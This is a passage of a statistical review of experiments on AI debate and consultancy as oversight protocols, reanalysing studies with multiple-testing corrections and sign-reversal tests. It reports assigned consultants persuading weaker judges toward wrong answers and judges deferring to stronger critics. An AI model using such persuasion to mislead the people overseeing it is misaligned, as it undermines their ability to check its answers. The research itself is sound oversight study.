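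Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test on the change in accuracy when single judges answered the same question twice. They used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two groups as separate samples, to compare final accuracy between protocols. They then applied the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. For the open models, they used a permutation test that keeps all verdicts on the same claim together.

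Corrected p-values can make an individual result look weaker than it was. In the condition without an installed belief, Carro and colleagues report p = 0.044 for GPT-5.2's improvement after debate and p = 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's decline. Exact McNemar tests on the numbers of changed answers give p-values of 0.0074 and 0.0169, and multiplying these by six and four, respectively, reproduces the published figures. The uncorrected values are the relevant ones for a single comparison planned in advance.

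Claude's results also show why the comparison between protocols needs its own test. Its accuracy fell 7.8 points after consultancy (p = 0.041) and 6.3 points after debate (p = 0.068). Only the first decline is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is not (z = 0.4). Carro and colleagues correctly conclude from their direct comparison that neither protocol did better with this judge.

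### People after debate and after consultancy

Debate appears to raise people's accuracy, and consultancy appears to lower it slightly. Carro and colleagues report how many people changed their answers, which gives discordance rates of 0.25 for debate and 0.425 for consultancy without any assumptions.

| | People | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
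|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 4 | 19 | +16.3 | 4.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 18 | 16 | −2.5 | 7.3 |

The two changes differ by 18.8 points, with a standard error of √(4.9² + 7.3²) = 8.8. That gives z = 2.1, p = 0.03 and an interval from about +2 to +36 points. Assuming a discordance rate of 0.4 for both protocols gives z = 2.0. This is some evidence that debate changed accuracy more than consultancy did.

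There is almost no evidence of a reversal in which consultancy harms people and debate helps them. The decline under consultancy is two people out of 80, about a third of a standard error. The Gail–Simon Q is 0.1, well below the critical value of 2.71.

Even the evidence for a difference in size depends heavily on the two groups' starting accuracy. The debate group was 10 points less accurate before reading any arguments, which accounts for more than half of the 18.8-point difference. Comparing only the final accuracies gives debate a lead of 8.9 points, with z = 1.2. The groups also differed in other ways. About 60% of the consultancy group held the correct general belief about the topic, compared with 51% of the debate group, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate.

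Participants in two other experiments also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion began, so their results are a useful check. Judging from the percentages, one experiment had 127 people, who gained 11.0 points, and the other had 105, who gained 3.8. Pooling all three groups gives 324 people, who started at 48.5% and gained 10.2 points, with a standard error of 2.8. The pooled result is stronger evidence that debate helps people than the headline result, although the estimated benefit is smaller. The difference from consultancy shrinks to 12.7 points (z = 1.6, p = 0.10), and most of the uncertainty in it comes from the small consultancy group.

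Any advantage of debate over consultancy seems to come from fewer people abandoning right answers. In the original group, 16 of the 39 people who started with the wrong answer corrected it after consultancy, compared with 19 of 54 after debate, so consultancy did at least as well on this measure. But 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 after debate. Half the consultants argued for the false statement, so we would expect this pattern if people often believed whichever side they heard.

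### GPT-5.2 against Claude Sonnet 4

The model judges' results are a more promising candidate for a reversal. The table shows these results without installed beliefs. The last column gives each change divided by its standard error. Calculating this ratio requires the number of changed answers, which Carro and colleagues report only for the first five models.

| Judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) | Change (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | z |
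|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | +5.6 | 2 | 13 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 | 0 | 6 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 | 11 | 10 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.5 | 11 | 8 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | −6.3 | 17 | 5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | −9.6 | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | −11.6 | | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 | | | |

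If Carro and colleagues had planned to compare only GPT-5.2 and Claude, the pair would have passed every test above. The interaction test gives z = 3.8. Both changes are significant, and they go in opposite directions. The Gail–Simon Q is 6.8, well above the 2.71 threshold.

However, we picked this pair after seeing the results. If debate had no effect on any of the eight judges and their errors were independent, the most favorable pair would still pass the two-condition Gail–Simon test about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a pair chosen in advance. If debate truly harmed one judge and had no effect on the other seven, at least one of the seven would appear to benefit enough to pass about 30% of the time. Counting the conditions with installed beliefs, the paper has 28 combinations of model and condition for this type of debate. With no true effects, the best pair among 28 independent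 results would pass 58% of the time.

The Gail–Simon test for eight conditions accounts for the choice among the eight judges. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash contribute 8.4 and 6.2 to Q⁺, which totals 14.6. Gemma's decline alone makes Q⁻ larger than Q⁺ at any possible discordance rate, so Q, the smaller of the two, is also 14.6. This exceeds the critical value of 9.29, with p = 0.006. Gemini 3 Flash changed only six answers, too few for a reliable normal approximation, but converting the exact McNemar p-values to z-scores still gives a Q of 11.8.

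The bigger worry is that the roughly 198 verdicts per model cover only about 99 subtopics, each in two argument orders. Carro and colleagues justify using standard paired tests for single judges by showing that verdicts on the same topic are nearly uncorrelated. But two versions of the same debate are much more alike than two debates about the same topic. If each model changed its answer in the same way in both orders, the study would contain half as much information and Q would fall to 7.3 (p = 0.11). The result stays significant if the correlation between the two versions is below about 0.57, or below 0.27 with the exact p-values. The judges also read the same debates, but the test assumes independent conditions.

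Claude's decline is weaker evidence that debate does harm than it appears. Claude abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers (10%) and corrected 5 of its 28 wrong ones (18%). Its accuracy fell because it started with nearly six times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a little random switching would be enough to explain the decline. By contrast, GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and abandoned only 2 of its 168 right ones. Neither result recurred in the condition with installed beliefs, where GPT-5.2 gained 1.0 points on average and Claude lost 1.5, and neither change was significant.

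Gemma is a better choice for the negative side. Its 24.8-point decline remains significant (p < 0.01) after correction for 18 tests on open models, although it comes mainly from debates in which the argument for the true statement came second.

### People against models, and right beliefs against wrong ones

The paper's main claim is about a difference between people and models. The data support a change of sign for Gemma and Claude, because the pooled human gain of 10.2 points is 3.7 standard errors above zero and both models' declines were significant before correction. The data don't support even a difference in size for GPT-5.2, whose gain of 5.6 points is only 1.4 standard errors below the human gain.

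The models' high starting accuracy also makes the comparison uneven. Without installed beliefs, five of them began above 84%, while people began near 50%. Installing a true belief in half the runs and a false one in the other half brought the models' average starting accuracy close to that of people. With these beliefs installed, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.8 points after debate, almost exactly the pooled human gain, and GPT-4o gained 7.1, both significant after correction.

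The clearest reversal in the study does not show up in those averages. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 13.1 points when the model started with a true belief about the general topic, and lowered it by 11.1 points when the model started with a false one. These changes are 5.5 and 3.9 standard errors from zero, and the pair would pass the stricter sign test even if the two argument orders carried no independent information. Random switching can't explain this pattern, because it would move accuracy in both groups towards 50%, and debate moved the two groups further apart.

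Consultancy produced the opposite reversal with Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell by 17.0 points when the installed belief was true and rose by 10.0 points when it was false, as if Claude often deferred to the consultant regardless of its earlier belief. These results also come from a larger set of comparisons, and the p-values for the separate belief groups are not corrected for that.

It is unclear how far either result applies to judges with beliefs of their own. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have treated these instructions as conflicting. People with false general beliefs showed no such harm from debate. In the original group of 92, their accuracy rose by 24.4 points, compared with 8.5 points for people whose general belief was true.

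## Correcting for many protocol, task and judge comparisons

A researcher who compares two protocols on many tasks will usually find at least one task where the results reverse, even when the same protocol is better on every task. Suppose debate truly leads direct answering by 3 points on each of nine tasks, and each measured gap has a standard error of 4.4 points, the value for 128 questions and an assumed discordance rate of 0.25. Each measured gap then has about a 25% chance of being negative. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine gaps is negative is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%.

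| True lead on every task (points) | Chance that at least one of nine gaps is negative | Average number of negative gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 92% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |

Many of these grids would look like evidence that the task matters. With a true lead of 3 points everywhere, 56% of grids contain a significant lead for debate on one task and a negative gap on another. A paper could accurately say that such a grid shows debate helping on some tasks and not on others. Only about 2% of grids would contain significant gaps in both directions.

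### Ten conditions out of twelve

Counting wins across conditions may seem safer than relying on the gap between protocols in any single condition. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the 12 conditions that Jiang and colleagues tested. If the conditions were independent, this count alone would be significant at the 5% level, because equally good protocols would produce a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 in 3.9% of cases.

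But the 12 conditions share six sets of questions, each used with two judges. If a set happens to suit one protocol, both judges' gaps will tend to shift the same way. If we assume that the errors in the two gaps have a correlation of 0.5, the two signs match two-thirds of the time by chance, and a split of 10 to 2 or more occurs 7.7% of the time. If the signs always matched, the study would in effect have six conditions, and a split of 5 to 1 or more would occur 22% of the time.

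The conditions also share debaters, since all six sets came from just two pairs of stronger models. That leaves only two observations for predicting what would happen with a third pair. If either direction were equally likely, the results for two pairs would point the same way half the time by chance.

Counting wins also ignores the size of each gap, so a lead of 3.6 points counts the same as one of 27.5. For disagreement resolution, the large gaps with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking are better evidence than the number of wins.

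### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Running more significance tests makes a false positive more likely. If the protocols are equally good, four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance rises to 37% with nine tests and 86% with 39. Corrections for multiple testing replace the 5% threshold with stricter ones that depend on the number of tests being corrected together.

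The table applies three corrections to six invented p-values, sorted from smallest to largest. Without correction, five of the six would be significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
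| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which for six tests gives a significance threshold of about 0.0083. Only the p-value of 0.004 meets this threshold. Each test then has at most a 0.83% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive across all six is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

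The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/6.
2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

Here 0.004 and 0.009 pass, and 0.027 fails against 0.0125. The threshold can safely rise because the correction only has to cover comparisons with no true gap. Until the first false positive occurs, every result that has passed is real, so all the comparisons with no true gap are still left to test. Because the threshold only rises, every result that passes under Bonferroni also passes under Holm, and sometimes others do too.

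The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant:

1. Multiply 0.05 by each p-value's rank and divide by the number of tests.
2. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold.
3. Call that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

In the example, 0.031 is the largest p-value to meet its threshold, so four results are significant, including the one with a p-value of 0.027, even though it missed its own threshold of 0.025. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Comparisons that share a protocol may not meet this condition.

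### Which comparisons belong in the family

All three procedures need a list of tests, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. Chandrahas argues for including every comparison made, even those that a paper doesn't report, and illustrates this by ranking nine language models by their accuracy on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions. Chandrahas applies Holm to all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight pairs that are neighbors in the ranking. Three of the gaps between neighbors, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone.

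Restricting the family to the eight neighbors would not have changed the Holm results. The other comparisons all pass easily, so the same three results are tested last, against the same thresholds, in either family. The Bonferroni threshold, however, would be 0.0063 with eight tests and 0.0014 with 36.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) uses much smaller families of comparisons. In the experiment, three language models discussed 20 economic events under different rules about which messages they could see. Zargari Marandi applied the Holm correction separately to each pair of protocols, usually across all three measures: how often the models referred to one another, how varied their wording was, and how far their forecasts converged. The study did not measure judge accuracy, but it shows how much the choice of family can matter.

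Two differences in how often the models referred to one another narrowly missed significance, with Holm-adjusted p-values of 0.069 and 0.051. Undoing the correction gives about 0.023 and 0.026, so the difference with the smaller unadjusted p-value ended up with the larger adjusted one. This happened because the second difference was in the same family as a very large difference in convergence, which was tested first and was significant. Holm therefore multiplied the second difference's p-value by two instead of three.

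The family, meaning the set of comparisons corrected together, should depend on the claim. A researcher who planned a single comparison, and would have reported it whatever the outcome, can reasonably treat it as a family of one. A researcher who claims that debate helps some judges has searched across judges, so the family should include the comparisons for all of them. Choosing the family is a judgment, and it is much more credible if the researcher makes it before seeing the p-values.

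### Nine tasks, four judges and five million model calls

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues has the largest grid of this kind described here, though its models are now several generations old. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every question had two possible answers.

Three of the nine tasks had hidden text: QuALITY (long stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles) and a version of the science test GPQA in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer. Five had no hidden text: ordinary GPQA, MMLU, PrOntoQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a test in which judges chose between two programs for solving a school mathematics problem. The ninth task, MMMU, included images, which everyone could see.

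The experiments took about five million model calls, but the main comparisons rest on 9 × 128 = 1,152 questions.

Kenton and colleagues pooled the questions by type of task, giving 384 with hidden text, 640 with none and 128 with images. For most experiments they ran each question twice with the answers swapped, and they averaged the two results before calculating error bars. They got their p-values from a paired permutation test, which works as follows:

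1. For each question, take the judge's score under both protocols.
2. Swap the two protocol labels at random on about half the questions, and recalculate the accuracy gap.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of these shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one.

The results for debate against direct answering were mixed:

| Judge | Hidden text (384 questions) | Nothing hidden (640 questions) | Images (128 questions) |
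|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | debate no better | direct answering ahead | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | debate ahead | debate ahead (p = 0.037) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate ahead | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | debate ahead | direct answering ahead | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate beat assigned consultancy more consistently, on all nine tasks. If the tasks were independent and the protocols equally good, one of them would win all nine only 0.4% of the time. Most of these tasks use different questions, unlike the 12 conditions in the study by Jiang and colleagues, so the count is stronger evidence. However, GPQA appears twice, and because one model produced all the arguments, the result is weak evidence about other debaters. The image task is also less clear, because the main text describes consultancy as significantly worse there,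 while the appendix lists the task as the exception to the low p-values.

Debate's lead over consultancy largely disappeared when the stronger model chose its own side. On hidden-text tasks, judges were then more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. This analysis reuses the assigned sessions, so it isn't independent evidence.

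Debate still had one advantage in the open version, in that judges were much better at rejecting the stronger model's wrong answers. That matters for oversight, but the samples are small. The model chose correctly on 88%, 84% and 71% of questions in the three task types, so it was wrong on only about 46, 102 and 37 questions.

In another experiment, debaters of different strengths argued against each other. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly on hidden-text tasks. Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. Six of the 12 from TruthfulQA involved ambiguous questions, so some of the measured errors may be due more to the test than to the protocol.

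### What the pooled p-values measure

Pooling makes smaller gaps detectable. At an assumed discordance rate of 0.25, the GPT-3.5 result corresponds to a lead of about 4 points on 640 questions. The non-significant result on the image task corresponds to a gap of about 7 points, but on only 128 questions.

The pooled test treats the 640 questions as one sample, so it tests whether debate helps on average across these five tasks. It can't show whether debate helps on some of them and hurts on others, or what would happen on new tasks. To generalize to new tasks, it is better to treat the five tasks as clusters. If debate's true advantage varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the within-task correlation would be only 0.01 at the same discordance rate. But with 128 questions per task, the design effect would be 1 + 127 × 0.01 = 2.27, which would raise the GPT-3.5 p-value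 from 0.037 to about 0.17.

### One p-value in six families

Kenton and colleagues used a 5% significance level and describe no correction for multiple tests. Their design contains 39 pairwise comparisons of protocols. The hidden-text tasks have four protocols, including one in which the judge reads the text, which makes six pairs for each of four judges, or 24 comparisons. The tasks without hidden text have three protocols and therefore three pairs, which adds 12 comparisons across the four judges and three more on the image task.

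The GPT-3.5 result, the only significant lead for debate on tasks without hidden text, depends on which of these comparisons belong in the family:

| Family | Tests | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only | 1 | passes | passes |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 | 2 | fails | fails |
| All judges except Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | fails | fails |
| All four judges | 4 | fails | passes if the two other p-values are smaller |
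| Debate against direct answering, all task types | 9 | fails | passes if the six unstated p-values are smaller |
| Every pair of protocols | 39 | fails | passes if at least 28 others are smaller |

The GPT-3.5 result is not significant after Holm correction in any family of tests that includes Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemini Pro 1.0's p-value of 0.1 is larger than GPT-3.5's, so at least two tests remain when the procedure reaches GPT-3.5, and the threshold can't exceed 0.025. This holds whatever the other p-values are.

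Under Benjamini–Hochberg with four judges, the result passes only if Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both have p-values low enough to put GPT-3.5 in third place. The threshold is then 0.0375, and the result passes by 0.0005. Estimating a p-value near 0.037 from 10,000 random shuffles gives a standard error of at least 0.0019, which is larger than that margin, so running the same test again could easily reverse the outcome.

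A larger family can also set a looser threshold than a smaller one. In both of the missing results, direct answering was ahead, so stronger evidence that debate hurts those judges would make it easier to conclude that debate helps GPT-3.5. Kenton and colleagues consider Gemini 1.5 Pro uninformative as a judge on these tasks because it is the same model as the debaters and has the same information. Without that judge in the family, the GPT-3.5 result fails. The family of 39 has a similar problem. Twelve of its comparisons test whether judges do better when they can read the hidden text, which they clearly do, and each of these easy results loosens the threshold for the uncertain ones.

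### Hidden text against visible text

For three of the four judges, the 2024 results show no change of sign between hidden-text tasks and tasks with nothing hidden. GPT-3.5 did better after debate on both types of task. Gemini Pro 1.0 gained on hidden-text tasks and had no significant gap on the others. Gemma 7B did not gain on either type.

Of the four judges, only Gemini 1.5 Pro did better after debate in one setting and better alone in the other. If debate had no effect on any judge when nothing was hidden, at least one of four independent judges would still show statistically significant harm about 10% of the time. To keep that risk at 5%, the p-value for the harm must be below about 0.025, which means a loss of at least 4.4 points at a discordance rate of 0.25.

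This reversal is still plausible. Debaters can give Gemini 1.5 Pro information it lacks when the text is hidden, but when nothing is hidden, it is judging arguments from a copy of itself, which can add no information and may confuse it. A real reversal here would mainly show that debate stops helping when the judge doesn't need help. That is much less useful to a developer than a reversal among judges that do need help.

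The two versions of GPQA offer a cleaner comparison because they draw on the same collection of questions, with and without a hidden explanation. But if the samples are independent, with 128 questions in each and a discordance rate of 0.25, the two accuracy gaps would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Weak judges against strong judges

The Gail–Simon test can also check the other claimed reversal, in which only a judge of medium strength seems to gain from debate when nothing is hidden. With four judges, the test's statistics for positive and negative effects must both exceed 5.43 to support a reversal.

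GPT-3.5 contributes about 4.4 to the side that favors debate, which is not enough on its own for the test to pass. The result therefore depends on Gemini Pro 1.0, whose gap wasn't significant. If that gap favored direct answering, the test fails no matter how much debate hurt the other two judges. If it favored debate, the total for that side rises to 7.1. The test would then pass with p = 0.02 if the losses for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were each just significant at the 5% level. This p-value would be approximate because the four judges share the same questions.

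Kenton and colleagues interpret this pattern cautiously. They suggest that Gemma 7B is too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini 1.5 Pro has no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that the two judges in between show either a small benefit from debate or none. The explanation for Gemini 1.5 Pro follows from the design, so they could have given it before running the experiment. The explanation for Gemma 7B came after the results, so it needs to be tested on new data. Elasky and colleagues have since reported that debate improves on consultancy only when the judge is above some threshold of capability. This fits the explanation for Gemma 7B, although they compared debate with consultancy rather than direct answering.

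### When correction does more harm than good

There is a good case for leaving exploratory results uncorrected. Kenton and colleagues wanted to check how the protocols behave with finished models before using the protocols in training, which costs much more. In work like this, wasting one follow-up experiment on a false lead is less harmful than missing an effect that may never be followed up.

Corrections make missed effects much more common. If debate truly led by 5 points on the 640 questions, an uncorrected test would detect the lead 72% of the time at a discordance rate of 0.25. A Bonferroni correction for four judges cuts this to 51%, and one for all 39 comparisons cuts it to 25%. Corrections can also seem arbitrary, because a team that reports results for four judges in one paper faces a stricter threshold than four teams that each report results for one.

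These arguments help decide what to test next, but they don't justify treating an uncorrected result as established. Kenton and colleagues mostly avoid doing that. They call the comparison with direct answering mixed, concede that strong evidence for debate would require a clear win over that baseline, and describe their results overall as only weakly promising for debate. A correction would barely change those conclusions. It matters more when later readers cite the GPT-3.5 result as evidence that the best protocol depends on the judge.

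A multilevel model can reduce false alarms without a significance threshold. It estimates all the gaps together and pulls each one towards the average, with the noisiest moving most. Suppose debate leads by 3 points on average, the true gaps vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one task has a measured gap of −4 with a standard error of 4.4. The weight on that task's own result is

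3² / (3² + 4.4²) = 0.32,

so the estimated gap is 3 + 0.32 × (−4 − 3), or about +0.8 points. The apparent reversal is gone from the estimate, but the model still gives a 38% chance that debate truly does worse on that task. The average and the spread are assumptions here. A real analysis would have to estimate both, and nine tasks are too few to estimate the spread well.

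## How prompts, answer order and scoring rules move the gap

A confidence interval for an accuracy gap accounts only for the choice of questions. The gap also depends on other choices, such as the wording of the judge's prompt, which answer the judge reads first, and the rule for converting verdicts into a score. These choices can move the gap by more than the width of its interval, and a few can change its sign.

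### Five pairings of debater and judge

The best evidence on prompts comes from Elasky and colleagues, who compared debate with open consultancy in five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive-programming problems, and the other two on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and producing the exact output grid. The judge saw the whole problem, and the solutions were the same under both protocols, so any gap comes from what the judge read afterwards.

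They scored the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For "correct" verdicts, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge marks "correct", and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The table gives debate's lead in points of macro-F1, with the share of problems each model solves alone in brackets.

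| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Debate minus consultancy | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 | < 0.001 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 | < 0.001 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 | 0.003 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 | 0.234 |
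| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 | 0.930 |

The three large gaps remain significant after a Holm correction across these five comparisons. The largest of their p-values, 0.003 for Opus, is below its threshold of 0.0167, while the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.234, is above its threshold of 0.025. The paper contains about 30 such comparisons, and Elasky and colleagues leave any correction across all of them to the reader. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0017. The Opus result doesn't meet that threshold, but the other two probably do.

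The two small gaps are informative because the samples are large. The authors calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.3 points with gpt-oss and 4.6 points with the smaller Qwen pair, so a lead near 14 points is very unlikely in either pairing. Comparing the first and fourth rows gives z = 5.7 if we treat them as independent. This is strong evidence that debate's advantage depends on the models.

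The gaps differ in size, but there is no sign of a reversal. The only negative gap in the table is about a tenth of a standard error below zero.

### What the critic has to add

According to Elasky and colleagues, criticism helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's in one (gpt-oss) and 0.7 points above it in the other (Qwen). Being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't explain which critics helped, because that is true of all the stronger models, including the two whose criticism didn't help.

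This explanation is hard to test with only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the two unsuccessful pairings at the bottom one time in ten, and the paper considers more than one measure. It calls the explanation a well-supported hypothesis within its own set of models, not a law. It also notes that both logic pairings gained, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general capability or the task.

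The first condition may also follow almost directly from how debate's lead is calculated. In all three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. If the judge mostly adopts the critic's view, its score after debate is roughly the critic's score, and debate's lead is roughly the critic's score minus the judge's score without a critic.

The evidence for the second condition is mixed. Reviewers of the transcripts found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one, while the successful judges kept checking. But in a later forum post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's skill, with the judge largely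 deferring to the critic. A judge can write out a verification and still adopt the critic's conclusion. The problems the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder, which would explain some of the drop.

### A simpler prompt and a larger judge

The +14.0 gap in the first row depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example by hand, to treat the proposer's defense of its own solution as biased, to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. In the transcripts, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge sometimes made up counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and used them to overrule a proposer and critic who had both correctly endorsed the solution. They removed all four instructions and had the judge rule again on the same transcripts. They also did this with Qwen3.5-122B,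 a judge as strong as the debaters.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 | +4.5 to +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 | +0.8 to +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 | −0.5 to +4.4 |

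The simpler prompt alone halves the gap, from 14.0 to 7.3, and the larger judge alone cuts it by three quarters. With both changes, debate's lead is no longer significant. The drop to 7.3 is too large to be sampling error (z = 2.8, treating the two gaps as independent), and 7.3 lies outside the interval around 14.0. That interval correctly describes the uncertainty from the choice of problems, but it would have misled a reader who took it as the range of plausible values for debate's advantage with these models.

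Nearly all of the movement comes from consultancy, which ranges over 13 points, while debate stays within 1.4. We would expect this if the judge mostly adopts the critic's view, since a better prompt or judge then has little left to improve. In their original forum post, Elasky and colleagues say the skeptical prompt made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones. They now treat +7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

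Debate leads in all four rows, so the prompt and the judge's size change only how much debate helps. The trend still suggests that a reversal could occur if a judge were better than the critic but deferred to it anyway, because debate would then lower the judge's score.

The same prompt change had the opposite effect on another judge. With gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered the score by 2.4 points after consultancy and 5.5 points after debate, turning debate's 1.4-point lead into a 1.6-point deficit. Neither gap is significant (p = 0.23 and 0.27), and the change between them is about 1.6 standard errors. Part of the change may reflect formatting rather than judgment, because the share of debate verdicts in a readable format fell from over 99% to 87% without the longer instructions. A table listing only the sign of each gap would suggest that the prompt caused a reversal, but noise and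 formatting errors are more likely causes.

Earlier models showed this kind of sensitivity too. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt made consultants give up their assigned answer on an additional 3% of questions. Changes that helped Claude models sometimes didn't help GPT models. With the first judge prompt, the judge also ignored whether software had verified a quotation. Relabeling one side's verified quotations as unverified barely changed accuracy until the researchers rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more forcefully.

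Debaters that concede are a particular problem when comparing protocols. When a model assigned the wrong answer admits that it is wrong, the judge's accuracy rises, but the protocol is no better at handling a deceptive model. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their debaters' prompts to win arguments rather than to raise the judge's accuracy.

### What the consultant is allowed to say

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the prompt. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics. For each, they reported a full version of consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its solution in speeches, and a shorter version, in which the judge sees only the solution.

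| Models (mathematics) | Problems | Debate minus full consultancy (points) | Debate minus solution alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 721 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 745 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the consultant's speeches than after reading only the solution. After reading transcripts, the authors suggest this happened because the speeches led judges to agree with wrong solutions. So debate beats full consultancy partly because full consultancy lowers judges' performance.

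In the last row, the sign depends on the baseline. The post gives no interval for the −5.0. On code, the interval for the same two models was about ±3.3 points with 976 problems, so a 5-point deficit on 745 problems might well be significant if the variability is similar. The deficit disappears when the judge sees only the critic's opening statement, with both scores at 0.625. For this weak judge, the harm seems to come from the later rebuttals and not from having a critic.

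The gpt-oss pairing also gained from debate on mathematics by the usual comparison, though it showed no clear gain on code. Whether debate helps can therefore vary by task for the same pair of models.

Debate's extra computation does not explain its advantage, at least on code. Elasky and colleagues matched that computation by running two independent consultants. The larger Qwen judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003).

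### Rounds, examples and written reasoning

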